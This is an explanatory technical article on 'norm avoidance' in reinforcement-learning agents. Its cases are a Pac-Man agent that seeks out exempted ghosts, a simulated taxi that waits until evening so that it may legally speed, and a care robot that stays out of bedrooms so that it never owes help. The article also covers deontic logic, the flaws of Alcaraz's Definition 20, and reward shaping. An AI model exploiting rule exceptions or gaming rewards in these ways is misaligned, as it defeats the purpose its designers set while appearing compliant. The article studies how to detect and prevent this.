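# Mitigating norm avoidance in reward-trained agents through reward shaping and advisor design

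## Norms, exceptions and agents trained by reward

Norm avoidance occurs when an artificial agent follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose, usually by bringing about an exception and then using it. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers who want such programs to respect traffic law or social convention give them norms, which are rules that require or forbid something, often only under certain conditions. Many norms have exceptions, and an agent will eventually learn how much reward it can earn by using them.

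The name "norm avoidance" dates from 2025. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, illustrates the behaviour with a variant of the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze collecting food pellets while ghosts wander about. In the "vegan" variant, a norm forbids it to eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it to protect itself. Eating ghosts still earns points, so an agent trained to score has a reason to walk up to orange ghosts and eat them. The agent breaks no rule, but it deliberately creates the emergencies for which the designer intended the exception.

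Alcaraz offers this as an argument about incentives and does not test it on a trained agent. He takes the example from *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), but none of the eight sets of norms tested in that paper contains an exception for an adjacent orange ghost. The paper does give the game's scoring. A food pellet earns 10 points, clearing the maze earns 500, and each move loses 1. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared", and eating one in that state earns 200. The highest possible score is generally 2,170, or 1,370 if Pac-Man eats no ghosts, so the norm rules out more than a third of the total.

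### How reward becomes behaviour

Reinforcement learning models the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives after each step. In Pac-Man, a state records where Pac-Man and the ghosts are and whether the ghosts are scared, and the actions are moving in one of four directions or standing still. A policy assigns an action to every state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones in this total.

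Q-learning, the method behind most of the work on norm avoidance, does this by keeping a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The number estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. After every step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, the program corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

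The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and the estimate based on the latest step. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference that each update removes.

Suppose a scared orange ghost is two cells away and Pac-Man steps towards it. The agent has already learned that eating an adjacent ghost is worth 200, but its estimate for the step towards the ghost is still 0. The step loses 1 point, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, so the new estimate is 0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 200 − 0) = 89.5. A second repetition raises it to 134.25, and with more it settles at 179. The step's value comes entirely from what the agent can do in the next cell, and the same update then gives value to the step before it. Over many games, the raised estimates form a trail towards the ghost. Nobody has to program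 the agent to seek exceptions, and the update rule has no term for whether the agent has a good reason to approach the ghost.

Neufeld and colleagues' score-seeking Pac-Man agent ate about 1.7 ghosts per game when no norm was in force. A supervising program that removed forbidden moves from its choices reduced this to about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, mostly eaten when scared ghosts hemmed Pac-Man in. The researchers then added a permission that let Pac-Man eat as many ghosts as it liked for the rest of the game once it had violated the norm by eating one. In 1,000 games it committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the rise in violations to the extra points, which taught the agent to get into situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost.

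That is nearly the mechanism of the orange-ghost example, but the permission here applies only after a real violation, whereas norm avoidance involves none. The evidence is also weak, since a rise from roughly 43 violations to 55 in 1,000 games could be chance. A similar test, in which the permission covered only ghosts of the colour already eaten, gave 57. A drift towards exempted situations is a sensible reading of these results, but they do not establish it.

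### When a norm binds

Saying exactly what the agent gets away with requires a notation for norms, which researchers in this field borrow from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. F(p | q) forbids p if q holds, O(p | q) makes p obligatory if q holds, and P(p | q) explicitly permits p if q holds. An explicit permission can act as an exception to a prohibition. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example that drivers may not proceed at a red light, but may turn right at one if it is safe. To apply these two rules, a program also needs definitions, for instance that turning right counts as proceeding and that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

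Pac-Man can eat only scared ghosts, so the vegan norm can take the form F(eat | scared), with the exception P(eat | orange ghost adjacent). The norm is activated when its condition holds, here when a ghost is scared, and defeated when it is activated but an exception applies. Pac-Man complies if it does what the norm requires, whether or not the norm is in force at that moment. It violates the norm only if it fails to comply while the norm is activated and not defeated.

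| Situation | Activated | Defeated | Complied with | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ghost is scared | no | no | nothing to comply with | no |
| Scared blue ghost near, no orange ghost adjacent; Pac-Man leaves it alone | yes | no | yes | no |
| The same, but Pac-Man eats it | yes | no | no | yes |
| Scared orange ghost adjacent; Pac-Man leaves it alone | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The same, but Pac-Man eats it | yes | yes | no | no |

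Alcaraz distinguishes non-compliance from violation, which most writers treat as the same thing, because an agent that avoids a norm (the bottom row) does what the norm forbids without committing a violation.

Logicians have long disagreed about whether that row should count as free of violations. On one view, a permission leaves the original duty standing, so a person who uses it still falls short of the ideal and the record should show one violation. On the other, which Alcaraz credits to Marek Sergot and Henry Prakken, the exception removes the duty in that situation, so there is nothing to violate. Alcaraz builds on the second view. The first would remove the incentive to approach orange ghosts, at least for an agent that puts avoiding violations before scoring points, but it would also record a violation for every genuine act of self-defence, leaving little point in having the exception.

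### Ranking violations above reward

A designer can train an agent to respect a norm by subtracting points for each violation, but it is hard to choose how many. If the reward for a violation has no upper limit, no fixed penalty is sure to outweigh it. Neufeld therefore treated compliance as a separate objective, in a method he called norm-guided reinforcement learning. The agent learns two Q-functions. Q_R estimates future reward as usual, and Q_V estimates future violations using a signal from an advisor, a component that checks the agent's behaviour against the norms. In Alcaraz's version, the advisor sends −1 for each violation and 0 otherwise, so the best possible Q_V is 0.

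The agent then chooses by lexicographic selection. Among the actions with the best Q_V, it picks the one with the best Q_R. Alcaraz works through an invented example of an autonomous taxi in a city. A customer is waiting beside the road, the speed limit is 50 kilometres per hour, and there is a parking space nearby. Stopping on the road is forbidden. Taxis normally have an exception, but it doesn't apply when there is a parking space nearby. The taxi earns 100 points for collecting the customer and loses some points for every moment the customer waits.

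| Action | Expected reward (Q_R) | Expected violations (Q_V) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | +100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 kph | +40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 kph | +60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 kph | +80 | −1 |

The first step removes stopping on the road and driving at 70, because each involves a violation. Of the two remaining actions, driving at 50 has the higher reward, so the taxi drives to the parking space at the speed limit. A penalty subtracted from the reward would have to exceed 40 points to produce the same choice. With a 30-point penalty, stopping on the road would still have the higher reward, 70 compared with 60.

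Under this ranking, no reward is large enough to justify a violation. This strictness causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Q_V is an expected value, so a one-in-five risk of a single violation appears as −0.2, and an agent that ranks strictly will give up any amount of reward to raise that to 0. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, warn that where some risk of violating a high-priority norm is always present, the agent may end up ignoring its lower-priority norms and its task altogether. Alcaraz suggests a tolerance margin as one way to avoid this. Strict ranking also fails to prevent norm avoidance, even though it seems the safest arrangement for the norms themselves.

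### Why the ranking lets avoidance through

The advisor sends −1 only when the agent fails to comply with a norm that no exception defeats. It sends 0 when the norm is not activated, when the agent complies, and when the agent does the forbidden thing under an exception. The failure arises because the signal Q_V receives does not distinguish these last three cases.

If there were no parking space in the taxi example, the exception for taxis would hold, stopping on the road would score +100 on reward and 0 on violations, and the agent would stop there. That is fine, since the exception exists for taxis with nowhere better to pull in. But if the taxi could influence where it meets the customer, it could steer the meeting to a street without parking. This plan would also score 0 on violations, so it would tie with driving properly to the parking space. The agent would then choose by its second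 objective, reward, which is higher for the street without parking.

So lexicographic selection favours avoidance. Whenever an agent can easily bring about an exception that earns more reward than compliance, the procedure selects it. Raising the weight of a violation doesn't help, because the agent commits no violation. Removing forbidden actions before the agent chooses, as the Pac-Man supervisor does, doesn't help either, because eating is permitted at the moment the agent does it. The norm even makes the exception more attractive. An agent with no norms would speed whenever doing so earned more reward. Once the ranking rules out speeding in ordinary circumstances, the agent can gain from speeding only under the exception.

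In one of Alcaraz's experiments, an agent is trained to drive a simulated taxi on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, collecting a passenger and taking them to a building. Norms forbid speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. The speeding norm has an exception for a taxi that is late, and the program counts the taxi as late if it has a passenger on board in the evening. The agent loses 1 point for a slow move and half a point for a fast one, but in this version of the game it loses nothing for time that passes while the taxi is empty. After two million training steps, the agent waited until evening, when the norms let it drive fast with a passenger on board, instead of going straight to collect the passenger.

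The taxi committed no violations on that run and scored 140.5, the highest total possible, so it was perfect by every measure the system recorded. The total is consistent with 45 points for the pick-up and 100 for the delivery, minus half a point for each of nine fast moves. At legal speed, the same nine moves would have lost it 9 points, for a total of 136. The difference of 4.5 points was enough to favour waiting because the ranking settles a tie on violations by any difference in reward. Alcaraz noticed the waiting while testing whether the taxi would follow its norms, so an agent can learn this behaviour through ordinary training without anyone building it in. But this was one run in a very simple world where the designer had set no penalty for waiting, so it doesn't show how often avoidance would occur elsewhere.

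Norm avoidance is easy to confuse with reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a faulty task reward to score highly while doing badly at what the designer wanted. A Pac-Man agent would be hacking its reward if it exploited a bug that awarded points for bumping into walls. In norm avoidance, the task reward can be sound, and the mismatch is between a norm's purpose and its written exceptions. Taxi passengers do want to arrive quickly, for example, but even a reward that measured the driving task perfectly would leave the evening loophole open. Alcaraz notes that the two problems can occur separately or together.

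## What counts as norm avoidance

Designers write exceptions for agents to use, so using one can't by itself count as norm avoidance. A taxi held up by an accident and a taxi that deliberately waited for evening may both drive fast with a passenger on board, and neither violates the speeding norm. A definition has to depend on how each taxi came to be late and what else it could have done. Most of the tools for such a definition come from deontic logic, where researchers in the 1990s studied how an exception to a rule differs from a rule about what to do after breaking it.

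### Exceptions and contrary-to-duty rules

Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, illustrate the difference with the regulations for a holiday cottage:

1. There must be no fence.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.
3. If the cottage is by the sea, it may have a fence.

Rule 3 is an exception that defeats rule 1, so an owner by the sea who puts up a fence violates nothing. Rule 2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect when someone violates another rule. An inland owner with a white fence complies with rule 2 but still violates rule 1, and has to pay any fine for that violation.

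Logicians had a lot of trouble with rules like rule 2. In a well-known puzzle, the law forbids killing but adds that anyone who kills must kill gently. Standard deontic logic, the earliest system, makes anything that follows from an obligatory act obligatory too. Killing gently entails killing, so the duty to kill gently produces a duty to kill, which contradicts the ban. Prakken and Sergot attribute this to the system's division of all situations into ideal and non-ideal, which provides no way to rank one bad situation above another.

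Treating rule 2 as one more exception does not solve the problem. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) translate the cottage rules into a logic-programming language in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, and they explain that the rule would then mean a fence is allowed if it is white, which loses part of the original ban. An advisor with that translation would report no violation for a white fence inland, and an agent that earned reward from fences would learn to paint them white. This would be a translation error rather than norm avoidance, because the ban on fences still applies and the agent is breaking it.

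In *Cancelling and overshadowing*, van der Torre and Tan (1995) named the two relations. Another rule can cancel an obligation, as rule 3 cancels rule 1 by the sea. A violation only overshadows the obligation, which remains in force even though it can no longer guide what the person does. In these terms, an agent avoids a norm by arranging for it to be cancelled.

Owners can't move a cottage to the coast in order to fence it, so the original example offers little scope for deliberately creating the exception. In *Reasoning about Obligations*, van der Torre (1997) discusses a version in which the exceptional circumstance is owning a dog, which an owner who wants a fence can easily get. He also proposes that people who know only that there is a fence should assume a violation, so that offenders have as few chances as possible to plead special circumstances. This rule deals with missing evidence,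 so it doesn't stop an owner who buys a dog for the sake of the fence and can show that the exception applies. That case depends on whether the agent can bring about the exceptional circumstance. Alcaraz calls this controllability and credits deontic logicians of the period, including van der Torre, with introducing it.

### Cause and intention

Dog adoptions rose worldwide during the COVID-19 lockdowns, and Alcaraz attributes part of the rise to people who wanted a way around the restrictions on going outside. Suppose a lockdown forbids going out except to walk a dog, and three people are out walking theirs. One has owned her dog for years, another adopted his during the lockdown because he had always wanted one, and the third adopted hers only so that she could leave the house.

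All three are doing the same permitted thing, but only the last is avoiding the norm, because he created his exception and would not have done so without the lockdown. The long-time owner is not avoiding the norm because she did nothing during the lockdown to create her exception. The dog lover did create his when it was useful, but he is not avoiding the norm either, because he would have adopted the dog anyway.

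This distinction is of little use to legislators. People can lie about why they wanted a dog, and a law strict enough to stop the liars would also stop genuine dog lovers. Alcaraz adds that people have a right to adopt a dog even if they only want to go outside. He argues that artificial agents, unlike people, can't have insincere intentions and have no rights, so a designer can demand ideal behaviour from them and not merely permissible behaviour.

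The claim about intentions is reasonable for a simple Q-learning agent, but the agent's reasons are still hard to find. If waiting at the kerb has a high Q-value, we can't tell from that value how much of it comes from speeding later. Alcaraz's definition therefore leaves out intentions and relies on which paths were open to the agent and which goals its designer had listed.

### Definition 20

Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the name. Alcaraz's thesis gives it a formal meaning in Definition 20, which he calls preliminary and specific to reinforcement learning. The definition applies to a single transition (s, a, s′), in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The transition is norm-avoidant if a norm n is defeated, the transition does not comply with n, and at least one of these conditions is not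 met:

1. External causes defeated n, and no alternative path to one of the agent's goal states complies with n.
2. The defeat occurred on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goal states, and no alternative compliant path leaves n undefeated.

A goal state is one in which the agent completes a task the designer has listed. A cause is external if the agent is not responsible for the defeat. The agent is responsible if it chose an action that made the defeat more likely than another available action would have.

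Ordinary violations do not count as norm avoidance, because n must be defeated. Creating an exception is not enough either, because the agent must also fail to comply with n. For example, a taxi that dawdles until it is late but then keeps to the speed limit has not avoided the norm.

The numbered conditions describe excuses. Condition 1 covers an agent that finds an exception already in place and has no other way to do its job. Condition 2 covers the dog lover. Adopting a dog is a permitted way to reach his goal of having one, and he can't have one without also acquiring the exemption. The woman who only wanted to go out has no such goal, so her walks are not excused. The list of goals replaces the intention used in the original example.

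The problem is the words "at least one". Taken literally, they make a transition avoidant if either condition fails, so an agent would have to meet both to be excused. But the conditions excuse different situations. One requires an outside cause, while the other covers an agent that defeats the norm on its way to something else. Alcaraz rules out the combination when he sets up his test cases, because an agent can't defeat a norm that something else has already defeated. The literal reading would therefore make every use of an exception norm avoidance.

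Alcaraz's own Case 1 shows the problem with Definition 20. An autonomous car has to reach a destination, but an obstacle blocks the road completely and there is no other route. The norm forbids driving on the pavement unless the road is completely blocked. Alcaraz judges that the car should drive on the pavement, and condition 1 supports this judgment. Condition 2 fails, however, because the car has no fully compliant path to any goal. Read literally, Definition 20 therefore classifies the car's behavior as norm avoidance, even though Alcaraz considers it correct.

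Alcaraz's commentary makes it fairly clear that he instead meant the two conditions as alternatives. He writes that the agent should not be responsible for defeating a norm that it later fails to comply with, and that if it is responsible, it should have had a legitimate aim, such as another task it could not otherwise achieve. A transition would then be avoidant only if neither condition holds, and the car in Case 1 would not count as avoiding the norm.

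### The six cases

Case 1 is one of six cases that Alcaraz built from three yes-or-no factors: whether the agent itself defeated the norm, whether a fully compliant path leads to the goal, and whether there is a second goal that the agent can reach only by defeating the norm. These factors give eight combinations, but he drops the two in which something other than the agent defeated the norm and there is such a second goal.

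| Case | Who defeated the norm | Compliant path to the goal | Second goal requires the defeat | Behaviour judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blocked road | outside cause | no | no | Drive on the pavement |
| 2. Blocked road with a detour | outside cause | yes | no | Take the detour |
| 3. Smart grid | agent | no | no | Use the optimal amount and buy nothing |
| 4. Smart grid with sharing | agent | no | yes | Share energy, then buy |
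| 5. Tram | agent | yes | no | Leave on time and keep to the limit |
| 6. Tram at a busy stop | agent | yes | yes | Wait for passengers, then keep to the limit |

Each case is a diagram with a few states, in which every action has only one possible outcome. Once an exception defeats a norm, the norm stays defeated. The last column gives Alcaraz's judgement of what a well-designed agent should do, which he did not derive from a survey or from law.

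In Case 2, the car meets the same obstacle, but it can also reach its destination by a longer road. The car did not cause the obstacle, but Alcaraz still wants it to take the detour because he thinks an agent should comply as far as it can, even when something else has created the exception.

The energy cases concern an agent that draws electricity from a shared pool. It may buy from the national grid only if it has consumed less than its optimal amount from the pool. In Case 3, it deliberately takes slightly less than it needs, which may waste energy in the pool, so that it can buy cheap electricity and store it until prices rise. The correct behaviour is to take the optimal amount and give up the purchase, even though the agent then never reaches its goal.

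Case 4 begins with the same low consumption, but the agent gives some of its energy to its neighbours, and the designer has listed sharing as a goal. The agent can't share without falling below its optimal amount. Because it has a good reason for doing so, it may then buy from the grid, so the correct behaviour achieves both goals. Alcaraz is less sure of this verdict than of the others and accepts that some people will disagree. They might say that generosity to the neighbours doesn't justify a purchase that the rule was meant to restrict.

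In the tram cases, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is behind schedule. In Case 5, the correct behaviour is for the tram to leave on time, which would let it reach the next stop without speeding. If it lingers instead, it picks up more passengers, earns more reward and becomes late enough to be allowed to speed. Alcaraz's trained taxi did something similar when it waited for evening.

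In Case 6, the tram should wait because the stop is busy and serving more passengers is a listed goal. The delay doesn't justify speeding, because the tram can make up the time by stopping more briefly at the next, quieter stop. The correct behavior is to wait and keep to the speed limit, even though this earns a lower reward.

If an agent needs only one of the two excuses, none of the behaviours in the last column counts as norm avoidance. This reading passes the main test, which the literal reading fails in Cases 1 and 4, but Case 6 reveals a smaller gap. The tram became late on a compliant path to serving more passengers, and it could not have served them otherwise, so condition 2 appears to hold. A late tram that then speeds would also be excused, even though Alcaraz considers it wrong. Reading "alternative compliant path" as a path to the next stop instead of a path to serving the passengers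 could close the gap, but his commentary suggests otherwise.

This happens because condition 1 depends on whether a compliant path to the goal exists, while condition 2 depends only on whether the defeat was necessary. Checking for a compliant path for every agent gives a simpler rule that matches all six verdicts. An agent may use an exception to reach a goal if no compliant path leads there and either an outside cause created the exception or another listed goal required it. Alcaraz doesn't state this rule, but it can be inferred from the table, where the exception is usable only in Cases 1 and 4.

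### How strict the definition is

On either reading, Definition 20 also covers agents that did nothing to make an exception apply. If an orange ghost wanders up to Pac-Man, and Pac-Man can walk away and still clear the maze, eating the ghost counts as avoidance even though Pac-Man didn't arrange the meeting. The definition in effect imposes a duty to retreat, though the exception for self-protection doesn't include one.

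The detour in Case 2 raises the same question. The norm permits driving on the pavement when the road is completely blocked, but the definition takes that permission away whenever another road exists, even if using it means a 200-kilometre detour. Sometimes the people who write a norm want a car to look for alternatives first, and they can write this into the exception, as in the example where taxis may stop on the road only if there is no parking space nearby. When they haven't, it is hard to tell whether they forgot or meant the permission to apply even when there are alternatives. Alcaraz answers that artificial agents should behave ideally. This is a defensible design choice, but a corrected agent may then not use exceptions that its designers wanted it to use.

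Condition 1 is also misworded, because it requires only that the alternative path comply with n, even if that path violates other norms. Suppose the only detour runs the wrong way down a one-way street. It complies with the norm about pavements, so under condition 1 it is an available alternative, and a car that mounts the pavement instead is avoiding a norm. The commentary refers to a fully compliant path, which is the sensible requirement.

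Whether a delay is legitimate also depends on which goals the designer lists. The trams in Cases 5 and 6 both wait to pick up extra passengers, but the delay is legitimate only in Case 6, where the designer has listed serving them as a goal. In Case 5 the passengers only add to the reward. A transport company could reasonably describe the same stop either way. Listing too many goals would give the agent a legitimate reason for almost any detour into an exception, and listing too few would make it abandon useful work.

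Alcaraz himself points out that the definition misses collaboration, in which two or more agents each defeat a norm that restricts another. For example, two delivery cars could take turns blocking a street so that the other may use the pavement. Neither car creates its own exception, so the cause is external to each, and condition 1 excuses both if there is no other route.

### Preventing a norm from being activated

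An agent can also escape a norm without relying on an exception, by making sure that the norm's condition never holds. Definition 20 doesn't cover this, because it requires a defeated norm and an act of non-compliance, and neither occurs here. Alcaraz and colleagues' broader description of agents exploiting loopholes to get round a norm's purpose would include at least some of these cases.

A care robot might be rewarded for cleaning and have a norm that obliges it to help any patient it finds on the floor. Helping takes time away from cleaning. If the robot never enters the bedrooms, it never finds anyone to help, so it commits no violations and has more time to clean the corridors. An agent that puts avoiding violations before earning reward benefits from staying out of the bedrooms for the same reason that the taxi benefited from waiting.

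The boundary between this and creating an exception can depend on how the norm is written. Alcaraz writes the pavement rule as a prohibition that holds if the road is not blocked, or F(drive on pavement | road not blocked). Read strictly, this norm is not activated when the road is blocked, so there is no defeated norm to avoid. The same rule can also be written as F(drive on pavement) with the exception P(drive on pavement | road blocked), and then a blocked road defeats it. If an agent blocked the road itself, it would be avoiding a norm only under the second version, which can't be right because both versions permit the same driving. Alcaraz treats the rule as having an exception despite how he writes it, and a fuller definition would have to cover both forms.

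Some ways of keeping a norm from activating should not count as avoidance. Suppose a norm requires vehicles to drive slowly near a school at closing time, and a delivery robot plans its round so that it is always elsewhere at that hour. The robot avoids activating the norm on purpose, but nobody should object, because the children are safer than if it had driven past slowly. Similarly, someone who never borrows money never has a duty to repay it, and no lender has grounds for complaint.

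The delivery robot and the care robot differ in whether staying away also removes the need behind the norm. The danger to the children comes from vehicles, so when the delivery robot stays away, it removes its share of the danger along with its duty. A patient on the floor needs help whether or not the care robot enters the bedroom, so staying out removes only the duty.

It also matters whether the norm is what keeps the agent away. The patient's need still persists when a courier robot delivers a parcel to the front desk and leaves, but the courier hasn't avoided anything, because it had no task in the bedrooms. A designer could check this for a trained agent by training a second copy without the norm and comparing where the two go. If the copy cleans the bedrooms every day and the norm-guided robot never enters them, the norm is keeping the robot out. A courier would go to the same places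 whether or not it was trained with the norm.

Escaping activation would then defeat a norm's purpose if the agent stays away because of the norm and the need the norm serves remains. This is a suggestion, not an established test. One obvious weakness is that the notation O(help | patient on floor) records when the duty arises but not what it is for, so someone has to write down the need separately. The comparison would also miss a robot whose task reward happened to keep it out of the bedrooms from the start. That robot would be just as useless to the patient, but the fault would lie in its task rather than its response to the norm.

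### Exceptions and outweighed duties

Alcaraz leaves open a difficulty that affects every verdict based on defeat. Some norms stop applying when an exception holds, while others still apply but are outweighed. The philosopher W. D. Ross introduced the term "prima facie duty" in 1930 for a duty that can be outweighed in this way. As van der Torre recounts, Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise to fulfil a weightier duty still recognises the duty to keep it.

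Van der Torre needed different methods for exceptions and prima facie duties in his logic. For exceptions, he added a ranking of situations by how normal they are to the usual ranking by how good they are. A cottage owner with a dog is in an abnormal situation, where the ordinary ban on fences doesn't affect which outcome is better. For prima facie duties, he used priorities, so an outweighed duty remains in force but ranks below the duty that outweighs it.

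The difference between an exception to a norm and a norm that is outweighed affects what an agent should do next. Alcaraz mentions an autonomous car that should keep off the pavement but may have to drive onto it to let a fire engine pass. If the fire engine creates an exception, the ban doesn't apply while the engine is behind the car, and the car may drive on the pavement freely. If the ban is merely outweighed, the car should mount the pavement only as far as the fire engine needs and leave it as soon as possible. But Alcaraz's definitions give the agent a single marker for a defeated norm, which has the same value in both situations.

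An agent that mistakes an outweighed duty for a cancelled one has a reason to seek out and fully exploit the situation that outweighs the duty, for instance by lingering in front of fire engines. An agent that makes the opposite mistake will keep minimising its use of a permission that the designer meant to give without reservation, like a seaside cottage owner who is allowed a fence but builds the lowest one he can. Alcaraz doubts that computation can easily settle which kind of norm an agent faces without more expert knowledge than his methods use, and he suggests studying agents' intentions in symbolic form instead. Until that works, the person who writes the norms has to decide which kind each one is.

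## Changing the size and timing of rewards

If an agent avoids a norm because avoidance earns more reward than compliance, a designer can try changing the rewards. Calculating how large the change must be requires a case with specific numbers. The most detailed case is the simulated taxi that Alcaraz trained, which waited until evening so that it could drive fast with a passenger on board.

### The taxi's world

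The taxi's grid has road, pavement and wall. The taxi has eight actions, each combining one of four directions with a slow or fast speed. It loses 1 point for a slow move, half a point for a fast one, and 10 points for driving into a wall. No action lets the taxi stand still, so it can only wait by driving around.

Two passengers stand on the map, a red one at the roadside and a black one at a parking spot. The agent loses 5 points for collecting the black passenger, which represents the time the passenger spends walking to the parking spot. Delivering either passenger to a building earns 100 points and ends the game. Otherwise the game stops after 60 steps.

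Under the norm against stopping on the road, collecting or delivering a passenger counts as stopping. Two stakeholders, a taxi company and law enforcement, set the exceptions to this norm and to the speeding norm. The company lets its taxis stop on the road while in service and speed when they are late. Law enforcement withdraws the permission to stop when there is parking nearby, so the taxi must not pick up the red passenger.

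Both of the company's exceptions depend on a clock:

| Steps | Time of day | In service | Late if carrying a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | morning | no | no |
| 10–14 | day | yes | no |
| 15–39 | evening | yes | yes |
| 40–59 | night | no | no |

The agent sees only a coarse version of this clock, which advances once every five steps.

In the first version of the game, Taxi-A, the agent loses points for every step. The best possible score without a violation is 79, and the trained agent scored 77. Alcaraz explains that the agent couldn't tell when morning was about to turn into day, so it took a step back instead of picking up its passenger.

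The taxi waited for evening in the second version, Taxi-B, where an empty taxi loses nothing for time. To help the agent learn anyway, Alcaraz added a reward of 50 points for collecting a passenger, or 45 for the black one. (He also built a Taxi-C, where a human operator can switch the speeding norm back on, and a Taxi-D with a tempting short cut across the pavement.)

During training, at least one action in ten was random so that the agent kept exploring. In Taxi-B, the average reward fell at first because the agent had discovered the bonus for the red passenger and then learned that collecting it was a violation. The agent needed many more steps to find the black passenger, after which the average rose again.

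### Does speeding explain the wait?

Alcaraz says the taxi waits because it is allowed to drive fast in the evening. He doesn't break down the score of 140.5, but it fits the earlier reconstruction of nine fast moves with the passenger on board. Nine slow moves would score 136, so waiting gains at most 4.5 points. It may well gain less, because a taxi that collects its passenger shortly before evening can drive fast for the rest of the trip without having waited. Alcaraz's explanation of the Taxi-A score implies that the agent could not collect anyone until its service began at step 10. If that also holds in Taxi-B, only about five of the nine moves would have to be slow, and waiting would gain about 2.5 points. Part of the wait would then be unrelated to speeding, since the taxi had to wait out the morning anyway.

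The 2.5-point gain is too small to make up for the discounting of later rewards. Alcaraz trained the agent with a discount factor γ of 0.99, so each step of delay makes every later reward count for 1% less. Without discounting, the gain would still raise the agent's total, because an empty taxi in Taxi-B loses no points for time spent waiting.

Take the case most favourable to waiting, in which the taxi could collect its passenger nine moves before evening. Seen from that moment, the discounted value of leaving at once and driving slowly is

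45 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹) + 0.99⁹ × 100 ≈ 127.8

A journey made entirely of fast moves is worth about 132.1 when it starts. If it starts nine steps later, it is worth 0.99⁹ × 132.1, or about 120.6. The taxi that waits is about 7 points worse off.

Shorter waits don't help. Each step of waiting turns at most one slow move into a fast one, which saves half a point, but it also delays rewards worth about 130, which reduces their value by about 1.3. The nine-step wait would be worthwhile only if the discount factor were above roughly 0.9964.

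So an agent that had learned these values accurately would have collected its passenger as soon as it could. This one didn't, possibly because the coarse clock makes five different steps look the same to it, which can distort what it learns about timing. The ranking could also be responsible, since the agent compares expected violations before reward. Alcaraz warns that strict ranking can reject a nearly equivalent action when the estimates have not fully settled, so a tiny error in expected violations could have ruled out the early pick-up. The grid may also differ from the reconstruction.

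The published figures aren't enough to settle this. Retraining the taxi without the exception for lateness would help, because if it still waited for evening, speeding could not be the reason. The taxi is still a real example of an agent that reached a situation where an exception applied and used it, but until someone runs that test, the 4.5 points are only a plausible reason it waited.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

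Designers of learning agents often add a term F to the task reward R to steer what the agent learns. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes this as training the agent on R + F while still judging it on R. The agent may, however, find a way to collect F without doing the task.

The classic case of a badly designed reward is a simulated bicycle from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen (2016) explains the problem with a smaller example in a set of slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each lap includes some steps towards the goal, which earn bonuses, and no penalty for riding away cancels these bonuses.

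Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each step the reward

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back loses it again. A full circle therefore earns nothing, apart from small corrections for discounting.

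The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged is short. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on until the game ends in s_N. The added rewards, discounted in the usual way, come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. What remains is

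γ^N · Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state is zero, the whole sum is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, so the agent's choices can't change it. Every policy loses the same amount from its expected total, so the best policy stays best. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the order of all the other policies stays the same too.

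The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings, one worth 0 points and the other 100. If the designer assigns them potentials of 1,000 and 10, the shaped rewards for reaching them are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, where γ is the discount factor. The worthless ending then earns more whenever γ is above 10/99. The paper's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a game stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. The taxi's game can end at its 60-step limit, where a discount factor of 0.99 would still leave about 55% of any nonzero potential assigned there in the total.

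This theorem is reassuring for a designer who wants faster learning, but it limits how much shaping can do to stop norm avoidance. If avoidance is the best policy under the current reward, it will still be the best policy after any potential-based shaping.

Suppose the designer of Taxi-B gives every evening state a potential of −20 to discourage evening journeys. If we ignore the discount, the taxi loses 20 points when evening arrives. When it delivers its passenger, it moves to a final state with potential zero and gets the 20 points back, so there is no net penalty. According to Bahrpeyma, revising the potential during training makes no difference, as long as each step uses the difference between the current potential of the state the taxi leaves and the updated potential of the state it enters.

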